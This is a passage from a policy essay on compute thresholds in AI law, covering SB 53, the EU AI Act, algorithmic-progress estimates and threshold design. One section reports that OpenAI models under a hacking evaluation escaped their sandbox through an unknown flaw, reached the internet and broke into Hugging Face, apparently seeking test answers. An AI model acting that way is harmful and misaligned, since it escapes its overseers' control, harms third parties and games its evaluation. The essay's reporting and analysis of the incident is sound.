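The main reply is that the proposal applies to large developers. If the bill defines "large" by revenue or something similar, a startup that spends $3 million on a training run would be exempt, as it is from most of SB 53. The dispute is then about that definition. A generous one would remove most of Sacks's concern, while a narrow one could exempt a well-funded startup that has a very capable model but no revenue yet.

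The hundredfold gap is also doubtful. It may be accurate for the largest training runs, but Anthropic's disclosure means that some frontier models are less than ten times above 10^25. If a legislature raised the threshold to 10^27, where Sacks places the leading models, it would no longer cover any of these smaller frontier models.

McCandlish added that the lower number might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so more of its models fall between 10^25 and 10^26. Hashim and colleagues quote an open letter, signed by critics as different as Steven Pinker and Nate Soares, which charges that Anthropic has "lobbied for self-serving regulation". McCandlish's point is some evidence against that charge, but not strong evidence, because Anthropic already does much of what such a law would require.

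The objection is still partly right, because a threshold of 10^25 would cover models no better than GPT-4 if a large company made them. Another transparency report costs a company that size little, but the cost would matter more if the duties became heavier, as they may in California. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a panel of experts has recommended requiring independent testing and letting the state order emergency shutdowns of dangerous systems.

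### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. KQED reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service connecting their isolated test environment to the outside. They moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently because they reasoned that it might hold the test answers. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

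OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its role in the break-in, which California's SB 53 did not require it to report. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, which could mean either the harm an incident causes or the compute used to train the model. KQED says no report was required because of the harm threshold, while McCandlish blames the compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

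The text of the law supports KQED's explanation. A critical safety incident has to be one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
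- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

OpenAI did lose control of its models, but nobody was hurt and no account puts the damage near $1 billion, so the remaining question is whether the incident involved deception. The law excludes only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion doesn't cover it, although KQED writes that it expressly does. A stronger reason the incident might not count is that exploiting a software flaw isn't obviously deception. A determined regulator might have argued that it was, and that models able to escape in this way show a higher catastrophic risk.

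McCandlish's explanation could also be true. The law only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below 10^26, so if both models KQED names were below that threshold, the details of the harm wouldn't matter. But OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train them, and McCandlish himself said that Anthropic doesn't know other developers' figures. The threshold may therefore have been a second reason OpenAI didn't have to report, but the definition of an incident was enough by itself. If legislators had set the threshold at 10^25 and changed nothing else, OpenAI would probably still have had no duty to report.

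OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, and to cover conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Neither change depends on how many operations were used to train a model. California published its own review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November. Its recommendations include broader incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Broader reporting would address the gap that KQED identified. Standards for all companies would also address the one McCandlish identified, if "all" includes developers whose models are below 10^26 operations. Hashim and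 colleagues report that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January.

### Capability that the training total misses

Better algorithms can make a model stronger than its total training compute suggests. Three other ways of adding capability change that total little or not at all. The leading American developers keep the details secret, so the best-documented example is still R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025.

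R1 started from DeepSeek's V3 model, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In an experimental version called R1-Zero, this raised the score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the later stages of R1's training took about a fifth of all the compute, which brings the total to about 4 × 10^24.

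California counts the operations used in reinforcement learning but gives them the same weight as any others. An extra 8 × 10^23 operations of reinforcement learning turned a mediocre solver of competition problems into a very good one, while the same number used for further ordinary training would have made only a slight difference. R1 competed with the best American models of its time, even though its training compute was less than half of the EU's threshold and about a twenty-fifth of California's.

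This gap may shrink as developers do more reinforcement learning, because their compute totals will then rise too. Those totals will also be less certain, because much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts, many of which fail, and the simple formula based on training text doesn't include them.

The computation a model performs when answering does not count towards the training total under any of these laws. R1-Zero's score rose from 71.0% to 86.7% when DeepSeek let it try each problem 64 times and took the most common answer. The model itself did not change. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so 64 attempts of 10,000 tokens each need

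64 × 10,000 × 2 × (37 × 10^9) ≈ 4.7 × 10^16 FLOP,

which is about two and a half minutes' work for one A100 at its full rate. Models that reason at length before answering make use of the same effect, and so do groups of agents that divide up a task. The Hugging Face break-in involved several models and more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. A threshold that assesses each model separately, on the day its training ends, cannot reflect what several of them can do together with a large budget.

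Training-compute thresholds don't count the computation used to run a model, and this omission is partly defensible. Users have to pay for that computation every time, so it doesn't spread as easily as a trained model, and the companies that run the models can monitor it. This defence is weaker for models that anyone can download.

A developer can also train one model on another's outputs, which researchers call distillation. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. The model then scored 72.6% on the same competition, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained the same base model with reinforcement learning.

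Distillation takes very little compute. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 1.5 × 10^21 operations, or around 0.04% of what Alibaba had used to train the original model. Counting the operations R1 needed to write the examples, as Recital 111 would, adds less than 50% to that figure. Neither total includes the compute used to make R1 good at mathematics.

A law could add the teacher's training compute to the student's total, but then a small model that runs on a phone would count as a frontier model if it had learned from one. As a compromise, the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model only if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. At the prices above, $5 million buys more than 10^25 operations, thousands of times what DeepSeek needed for its 32-billion-parameter model.

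## How fast does a fixed threshold lose its meaning?

If algorithms improve threefold a year, a widely cited estimate, developers can reach a given capability with a tenth of the compute after about two years. Other estimates range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, so the same reduction could take anywhere from about five years to under seven months. This calculation doesn't depend on chips, so a hardware limit would do little to keep capable models from falling below a threshold. It would do more to slow the growth in the number of models above it.

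### How long a tenfold fall takes

Let a be the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. A tenfold fall then takes

ln 10 ÷ ln a years,

which is 2.1 years if a is 3, one year if a is 10, and under seven months if a is 60.

Suppose a dangerous skill first appears in a model trained with 10^27 operations, ten times California's threshold. If the compute needed to reach that skill falls by a factor of a each year, and a is 3, then after 2.1 years other developers will be able to train an equally skilled model without crossing the threshold. For a skill that first appears at m times the threshold, the time in years is ln m ÷ ln a. At twice the threshold, with a still 3, it is under eight months.

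### How researchers estimate the rate

Ideally, someone would train models with 2020 methods and 2026 compute and test them. That would cost too much, so most researchers instead make estimates from the release dates, training compute and test results of published models.

The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. (Anson Ho also led the study of chip efficiency described earlier.) They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and looked at how well each predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They started from a known relationship,

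prediction error = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants. They then let N and D count for more each year, as if a newer model had extra parameters and extra text. The fit shows how fast that bonus grows, and therefore how much less compute a newer model needs for the same error. In their preferred version the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

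This estimate covers only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. It also treats all developers as equally good at any given date, which they are not. Compute and algorithms improved together over the period, so their effects are hard to separate. Ho and colleagues warned that their data contain no direct example of the 22,000-fold total gain that the trend implies for 2014 to 2023.

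*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses scores from many tests, which it puts on a common scale. It assumes that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where b stands for the quality of a model's algorithms. Models that share a training recipe but differ in size give k, which came out at 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To stay at the same capability, ln(compute) can therefore fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168 = 1.77 a year, a factor of about 6. Small errors in k matter a lot here. If k were 0.12, the answer would be 12.

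The highest estimate is from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several scores on an index of ten tests, Scher found the models that had reached that score with less compute than any before them. Scher then used a line through those models to estimate how fast the compute needed for that score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median of these lines is a 16-fold fall per year. A weighted average is 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title.

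The individual lines range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, partly because a line can start with a model that used far more compute than it needed. Grok 3 was the first to reach one of the scores, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with what Scher believes was far less compute. Algorithms could not have improved that much in a week. A commenter objected that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the average fell to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew that objection but still thought the method overestimates progress, because developers increasingly tune models to the tests and newer models do more computation when they answer. Even so, the commenter's forecast for the following year implied a 13-fold fall. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to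 200.

For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, used roughly a tenth of the training compute, and did better on tests. At that pace, the training compute needed for a given level of performance would fall 40-fold a year. However, the newer model costs more to use because it writes much longer answers.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviews the evidence and gives a best guess of 10-fold algorithmic progress a year, including later stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Ho adds that this guess might change from day to day. Company insiders tend to give lower figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4-fold a year.

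### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates partly measure different things. Ho and colleagues left out everything after pre-training, while the later studies include some of it. Ho's essay for Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first models to reason at length before answering brought an improvement equivalent to a roughly tenfold reduction in compute on some tests.

Better training data also raises the measured rate of efficiency gains. Ho notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a rate of 10-fold a year would make the later model about a million times more efficient. The two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Much of it probably came from cleaner text, and some from distillation. Studies usually leave out the teacher model's compute, which makes distillation look like a very large gain in efficiency.

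The size of the training run matters too. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together cut it by a factor of 7.9, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements overlap.

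They then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one, so its advantage grew with scale. Extending the trend to about 10^22 operations, the level they use for 2023, they estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. Measured in doublings, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and amount of text, two changes whose benefits depend on scale. A developer who stayed at 10^16 operations would have gained only about 20-fold in a decade.

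Their extrapolation is very long, since the LSTM experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of 10^22. But the finding matters for thresholds, because a one-time change of architecture can look like steady progress. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of models that use only some of their parameters for each token. As such models get larger, their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows 63% a year, but they stay about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. Every leading language model was already a transformer when legislators chose today's thresholds, so gains from abandoning the LSTM are weak evidence of how fast those thresholds will lose their meaning.

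Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, avoided this problem by starting in 2019, with GPT-2. For each year to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public collection of text, then trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations. Better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Moving from the recipe and text of 2019 to those of 2025 cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, well below the 44-fold expected from multiplying the separate factors. Patel and Han expect their figure to be lower than others because some improvements help only large models. They also used fairly easy tests and did not study synthetic data.

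| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pre-training of small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 5.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, extrapolated to large models, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 3.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 1.3 years |
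| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's best guess) | All training | 10-fold | 1 year |
| Scher, median | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 10 months |
| Scher, weighted average | The same | 57-fold | Under 7 months |

The broad estimates are more relevant to a threshold than the narrow ones, because a law that counts operations misses a capable model below the line whether its developer used a better algorithm, cleaner text or another company's model as a teacher. But they are also the least reliable. A rate of 3 is a cautious figure for calculations, and the true rate for copies of existing models is probably higher.

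### The first model and the cheaper copies

Scher distinguishes catch-up from progress at the frontier. Catch-up is how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Progress at the frontier is how much algorithms improve the best new models for a given amount of compute. Catch-up may well be faster, because developers already know that the capability is possible and can often train on the first model's outputs.

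*What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz's summary of their work with Brown on falling costs, gives the example of a program that recognizes images with 93% accuracy. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. In their account, the biggest spenders usually reach a new capability first, and a "critical period" follows before many smaller groups can afford to reproduce it, even if the first developer keeps its model secret. The biggest spenders don't necessarily lose their lead, because the same improvements let them train something better.

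Heim and Pilz think governments should use the critical period to prepare. For example, a leading developer could use its newest model to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Heim and Pilz doubt this would work as well in biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

A compute threshold can catch the first model with a given capability, which gives the regulator warning, but it will miss later models that match it using less compute than the threshold. The further the first model was above the threshold, the longer the warning lasts. Suppose the first model took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3. The table shows when training an equally capable model would take less compute than each threshold.

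| Rate of catch-up | Below 10^26 | Below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 18 months | 3.6 years |
| 20-fold a year | 6 months | 16 months |

The lower threshold gives a longer warning, but neither threshold gives any warning if the first model is below it. McCandlish said this was true of some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026.

Slower progress in frontier training methods also weakens a fixed threshold, because the best model a developer can train just below it keeps improving. The White House set its threshold at 10^26 operations in October 2023. If frontier methods have since improved threefold a year, a model trained with that much compute in December 2026 is about as capable as one that would have taken 3 × 10^27 operations with 2023 methods.

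### What it costs to cross the line

An H100 running at about 40% of its peak does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours,

or 29 days on 100,000 chips. At $2 to $3 an hour, a common range for renting an H100 in 2025, that costs roughly $140 million to $210 million. The chip shortage of 2026 may have pushed rents higher.

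Developers who own their chips pay less. An H100 bought for $30,000 and run constantly for five years, using $3,000 of electricity in total, costs about 75 cents an hour. At that rate, the run costs $52 million, not counting buildings and networking. Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million corresponds to about $1 an hour. Newer chips would reduce all these figures.

Heim and Pilz report that the price-performance of AI hardware doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the cost of crossing a fixed threshold falls tenfold in 6.6 years, so a run that costs $140 million now would cost $14 million in 2033. The cost of reaching a fixed capability falls much faster, because algorithms also improve. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of a = 3 each year, the cost falls by a factor of 3 × 1.41 = 4.2 a year, or tenfold in 1.6 years.

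### If hardware stopped improving

If chips hit a limit tomorrow and a dollar never bought more operations than it does today, the cost of crossing the threshold would stop falling. The cost of a given capability would still fall tenfold every 2.1 years, which is only six months longer than a tenfold fall takes now.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Tenfold fall in cost if chips double every two years | Tenfold fall in cost if chips stop improving |
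|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 2.9 years | 5.1 years |
| 3-fold | 1.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 10 months | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 6.2 months | 6.7 months |

A hardware limit matters less when algorithms improve faster. It makes a large difference only in the first row, which comes from experiments on small models.

Even this table exaggerates how much a hardware limit would help the threshold, because it shows costs and the law counts operations.

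### Does algorithmic progress need more compute?

That calculation assumes algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without better chips, which Gundlach and colleagues give reason to doubt. If most gains appear only at large scale, developers have to keep increasing their compute to benefit from them. Developers may also need more compute to discover these gains, since a method that looks unremarkable in a small experiment can be very valuable in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

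Suppose the objection holds in full, so that algorithmic progress, measured in doublings, is exactly proportional to growth in training compute. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, and higher spending accounts for about 3.5-fold of that. If chips stopped improving, growth would drop to 3.5-fold, which is 78% of the old pace in doublings. Algorithmic progress would then slow from 3-fold to about 2.4-fold a year, and the compute needed for a given capability would take 2.7 years to fall tenfold instead of 2.1.

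The objection is much stronger if spending also stops growing. Patel and Han's result gives some idea of what would happen then, because they compared recipes and text at a fixed amount of compute. At their rate of 1.57-fold a year, a tenfold fall takes about five years. Progress might be slower still, since the people who developed those recipes had more compute to work with every year. The small improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found to work equally well at every scale add up to only 2.6-fold in 11 years. At that rate, a tenfold fall would take 26 years, but the figure leaves out better data, later stages of training and any future replacement for the transformer.

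There is also some evidence that progress doesn't depend so heavily on growth in compute. Ho observes that models had improved over the year before the essay with little growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. Distillation doesn't require ever larger training runs either, if a good teacher model already exists.

Algorithmic progress could speed up even if hardware does not improve. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that if AI systems took over AI research, they might create dramatically better systems within months, even with fixed computing power. Limited compute for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model would slow them down, but more efficient algorithms would also let experiments and training use less compute. Ho expects the shortage of compute to slow progress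 more than the paper suggests, but does not rule out such an acceleration.

A hardware limit alone would therefore add months to a threshold's useful life. If spending stopped growing at the same time, the threshold might last years longer, unless automated research made up for the lack of compute.

### How many models will be above the lines

Meanwhile, more and more models cross the fixed thresholds. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected how many models would have done so by the end of each year through 2028. They expected the total compute available for AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of the 6.3-fold growth in their historical data and a more detailed forecast of 3.4-fold. They assigned 40% of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that.

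Next they divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In past years, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest had used about 90% of the compute, and models in the next tenfold range down had used about 9%. The largest model's share had varied widely, so they let it range from roughly 5% to 50%. They then filled each size range with randomly drawn models until its compute ran out, and repeated the process 1,000 times.

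| End of year | Above 10^25: median (90% interval) | Above 10^26: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The counts are cumulative, and each year adds more models than the last. The median number of new models above 10^25 FLOP rises from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028, while the number released each year within a factor of ten of the largest model's training compute stays at about 15. More models pass the fixed threshold each year because training compute is rising across the industry.

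Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 through 2023, using data from the same years that they had used to build the model. Every actual count fell within their 90% intervals, but this is weaker evidence than a test on new data would be. The first such test is 2025. Epoch AI has listed 33 models above 10^25, the newest from around the middle of that year, and this count is almost exactly on the forecast's median path. However, Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models are also above 10^25. If most of them are, the forecast was too low.

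The forecast for 10^26 is harder to score. Only two models on Epoch AI's list, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, have a numerical estimate above that threshold, and Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. Adding Grok 4, released in July 2025, would bring the count to three, the bottom of the range predicted for the end of the year. Some models on the list have no numerical estimate, so the true count may be higher. But if leading developers can improve their models without going above 10^26, as McCandlish's disclosure suggests, fewer models will cross the threshold than a forecast based on total compute suggests.

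Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached numbers similar to Kumar and Manning's with a different method. It projected the size of the largest training run and the number of notable models each year, then assumed that the other models would be distributed below the largest run as they had been in the past. Its median projection is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 if investment levels off and 80 if it booms. The median rises to 235 by the start of 2030. The agreement between the two studies is only mildly reassuring because both used Epoch AI's database of notable models.

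That database leaves out many lesser-known models, so the counts are probably too low, especially for thresholds far below the frontier. But not every model above 10^25 falls under the AI Act. Kumar and Manning note that some are available only outside the EU and that others may not count as general-purpose.

A hardware limit would considerably slow the rise in the number of models above the threshold, but not stop it. The forecast of 3.4-fold annual growth that Kumar and Manning used is the product of three growth rates: 1.35-fold for the number of chips, 1.65-fold for their efficiency, and 1.5-fold for the share of chips that AI developers use. If chips stopped becoming more efficient, the compute available for AI would roughly double each year, and a tenfold increase would take 3.3 years instead of 1.9.

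### Raise the number or lower it?

A threshold that covers too many models is a reason to raise it. Epoch AI concludes that a regulator will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. If the EU had raised its threshold in proportion to the largest training runs since December 2023, and those runs had grown fivefold a year, the threshold would now be about 1.3 × 10^27 operations.

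If a threshold misses models it should cover, that is a reason to lower it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers how governments could keep the option of stopping dangerous AI development, which would require a ban on training above some amount of compute. Barnett argues that if developers learn to train a dangerous model with less than that amount, governments have to lower the threshold. Eventually this stops being practical, for example if a single consumer graphics card is enough to train such a model.

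The same arithmetic applies to a law that only requires reports and safety plans. To keep covering every model as capable as one trained with 10^25 operations in December 2023, the EU would have had to cut its threshold to a third each year, to about 4 × 10^23. That much computing costs less than $300,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices, so many small companies and research groups would have to comply. By May 2025, Epoch AI had found at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 operations.

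After three years, the two corrected thresholds differ by a factor of more than 3,000, and the gap grows 15-fold a year. A legislator should raise the threshold to cover the leading models, but lower it to cover a fixed level of capability. The AI Act and SB 53 are both aimed at the leading models, which favors raising their thresholds. A threshold of 10^25 still includes GPT-4, but one of 1.3 × 10^27 would miss Anthropic's more efficient frontier models. Developers differ so much in efficiency that a single threshold can include old models it was meant to exclude and still miss new ones.

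## Can a threshold measured in compute be made to last?

A compute threshold can probably last for a few years if crossing it only means that a model gets tested. No way of designing a threshold lets one number keep covering both the leading models and a fixed level of capability. Some critics would stop using compute to set thresholds altogether.

### Should laws use compute at all?

The best-known critique, Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), calls today's thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker argues that nobody can predict the amount of compute at which a particular danger appears, which is where a legislator would ideally set the threshold. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, forecast how well a model predicts the next word but are much less reliable for specific skills. Researchers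 often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Hooker adds that fixed cut-offs work for quantities that hardly change from year to year, such as birth weight, but the relationship between compute and performance changes quickly.

Hooker also points to small models that beat large ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B. This comparison uses parameter counts, which exaggerate the difference in compute. Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters, but training it took only about five times as much compute, because Meta trained Llama on far more text. That is still a large difference for two models released seven months apart.

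Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump White House on AI, made a different objection in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. American banking law imposes stricter rules on larger banks, but banks generally still want to grow. Compute costs money, so AI developers want to use less of it even without a law, and a threshold gives them another reason. Ball thinks this leaves legislators with two bad options. If they raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow, the law covers only a few big companies that already test their models, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If they leave it unchanged, the law eventually covers much of the industry.

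A compute threshold probably gives developers little extra incentive to use less compute. Halving a run of 10^26 operations saves at least $70 million at 2025 rental prices, far more than a transparency report costs. But that saving means developers will keep finding ways to use less compute regardless of the law.

Heim and Koessler reply to Hooker that compute only has to work as a first filter, not as a measure of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that without some filter, developers would have to run safety tests on every new model, which many startups couldn't afford.

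This is a good answer to the complaint that compute is a poor measure of risk, but a filter is useful only if it catches the right models. Transformer's argument relied on the fact that the strongest language models had always been the ones trained with the most compute. If Anthropic's December disclosure is accurate, that was no longer true in 2026, so the threshold now has to be set well below the compute used in the largest runs.

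Both sides agree that the threshold has to change over time, but they differ on how to change it. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a shorter version of Hooker's argument written for policymakers, recommends "dynamic rather than static thresholds", and Heim and Koessler expect regulators to update the number regularly.

### Letting a regulator change the number

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this by delegated act, which changes details of a law without a new legislative vote. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object and can extend that period by three more. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for an international ability to pause AI development, cites this procedure as a way to revise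 thresholds quickly.

The Commission does not seem to have used it. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. In September, the text of the law at *AI Act Documents* still gave the threshold as 10^25.

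Article 51(3) also doesn't specify whether the number should go up or down. It mentions "algorithmic improvements", which are a reason to lower the number if the aim is to cover a fixed capability. It also mentions "increased hardware efficiency", which Heim and Koessler suspect reflects a misunderstanding, because better hardware changes only the cost of a run. They think the Act is meant to cover the most advanced models at any given time, since legislators who wanted to cover the models of a particular year would have named it. If so, the number should rise.

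California's legislators decided against giving a regulator this power. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal of this power among the changes made to satisfy opponents. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The legislature would have to pass another law to change them.

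The US Commerce Department had a similar power under the 2023 executive order, but President Trump revoked the order before the department changed its threshold. As far as the public record shows, no regulator has used such a power to change a training-compute threshold.

In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues suggest two ways to make regulators act sooner. Congress could let an agency set a new threshold before taking public comments. It could also require reviews at fixed intervals. A study found that US agencies were more likely to carry out reviews when they had a clear deadline, and every agency surveyed said reviews had improved its rules at least some of the time. Heim and Koessler propose reviewing the threshold at least every couple of months.

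Regulators can revise a threshold quickly, as the Commerce Department did around 2000, when it changed its export limits about twice a year. But it did so while computer makers were losing sales and pressing it to act. A company that finds a compute threshold too low has the same reason to press for a change, while nobody has a comparable commercial reason to ask for a lower threshold. A regulator who responds mainly to complaints will therefore tend to raise the threshold.

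### A schedule written into the law

A legislature could instead decide all the future numbers at once:

threshold in year y = starting number × g^(y − starting year),

where g is the yearly growth factor. NIST's dated key lengths follow the same idea. Developers would know years ahead which runs the law will cover, and nobody would need to measure anything.

The weakness is that an error in g compounds. Suppose a legislature in 2018 had set the threshold at a tenth of the largest run and raised it 11.5-fold a year, the growth trend OpenAI had just published. The threshold would have stopped covering any model years ago, and by the end of 2026 it would be about 2 × 10^30 operations, more than a thousand times the size of today's largest runs.

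A schedule could include a check. Transformer argues for a threshold that rises slowly, with each increase delayed until tests of the current generation have found nothing dangerous. This would prevent automatic increases, but it would also remove the certainty that makes a schedule attractive.

### A fraction of the largest run

A threshold could also follow the largest training run so far, an option Heim and Koessler describe, for example by staying at a tenth of it. A regulator could plan for a steady workload, since Kumar and Manning forecast about 15 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. No one would have to forecast hardware, because the threshold would rise only when somebody trained a larger model.

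However, leading developers keep the size of their training runs secret. The regulator would need confidential reports from all of them, and a company planning a run could not work out for itself whether the law would apply. One company's run could also exempt its rivals. Suppose the largest run is 10^27 operations, the threshold is a tenth of that, or 10^26, and a second company trains its models with 3 × 10^26. If the first company then trains a model with 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26 and the second company's next model is exempt, even if it is better than the last one. A law could reduce both problems by basing the threshold on, say, the fifth-largest run of the previous year and requiring the regulator to publish the number every January.

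A harder problem is that this threshold measures compute, so it misses developers who build frontier models with less of it. If the largest training runs now use around 10^27 operations, as David Sacks says, the threshold would be a tenth of that, or 10^26. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would be exempt, as they are in California.

Hooker proposes a different kind of relative threshold, which would cover the top 5 to 10% of each year's models, ranked by several measures including compute. Similarly, the EU sets its poverty line at 60% of median income, so the line rises automatically with incomes. Hooker's threshold would guarantee that some current models get attention every year, which would help new safety institutes gain experience. Models could also be ranked only against others of their type, such as biological models against each other.

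But a percentage threshold depends on which models are counted. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and 5% of those is over 100,000. On a list of 300 notable models, 5% is 15. Whoever decides which models belong on the list would in effect set the threshold, and many new small models would lower it.

### Adjusting for algorithmic progress

Governments correct money for inflation by expressing it in the prices of a base year. Effective compute applies the same idea to training. It is the number of operations a developer would have needed to get the same performance with the methods of the base year:

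effective compute = operations × a^(years since the base year),

where a is the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. If a is 3 and the base year is 2023, a model trained in 2026 with 4 × 10^25 operations counts as 27 times that, or about 10^27. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of a threshold at 10^25 operations of "2023-level effective compute". Such a threshold stays fixed in effective compute, but in ordinary operations it falls by a factor of a each year.

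There is no agreed way to measure the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. If a threshold of 10^26 operations were adjusted for four years of progress, it would fall to 1.6 × 10^25 at 1.57-fold a year, the lowest of the recent estimates. It would fall to 1.2 × 10^24 at 3-fold a year and to 10^22 at 10-fold. A regulator who relied on the wrong study could be off by a factor of more than a thousand.

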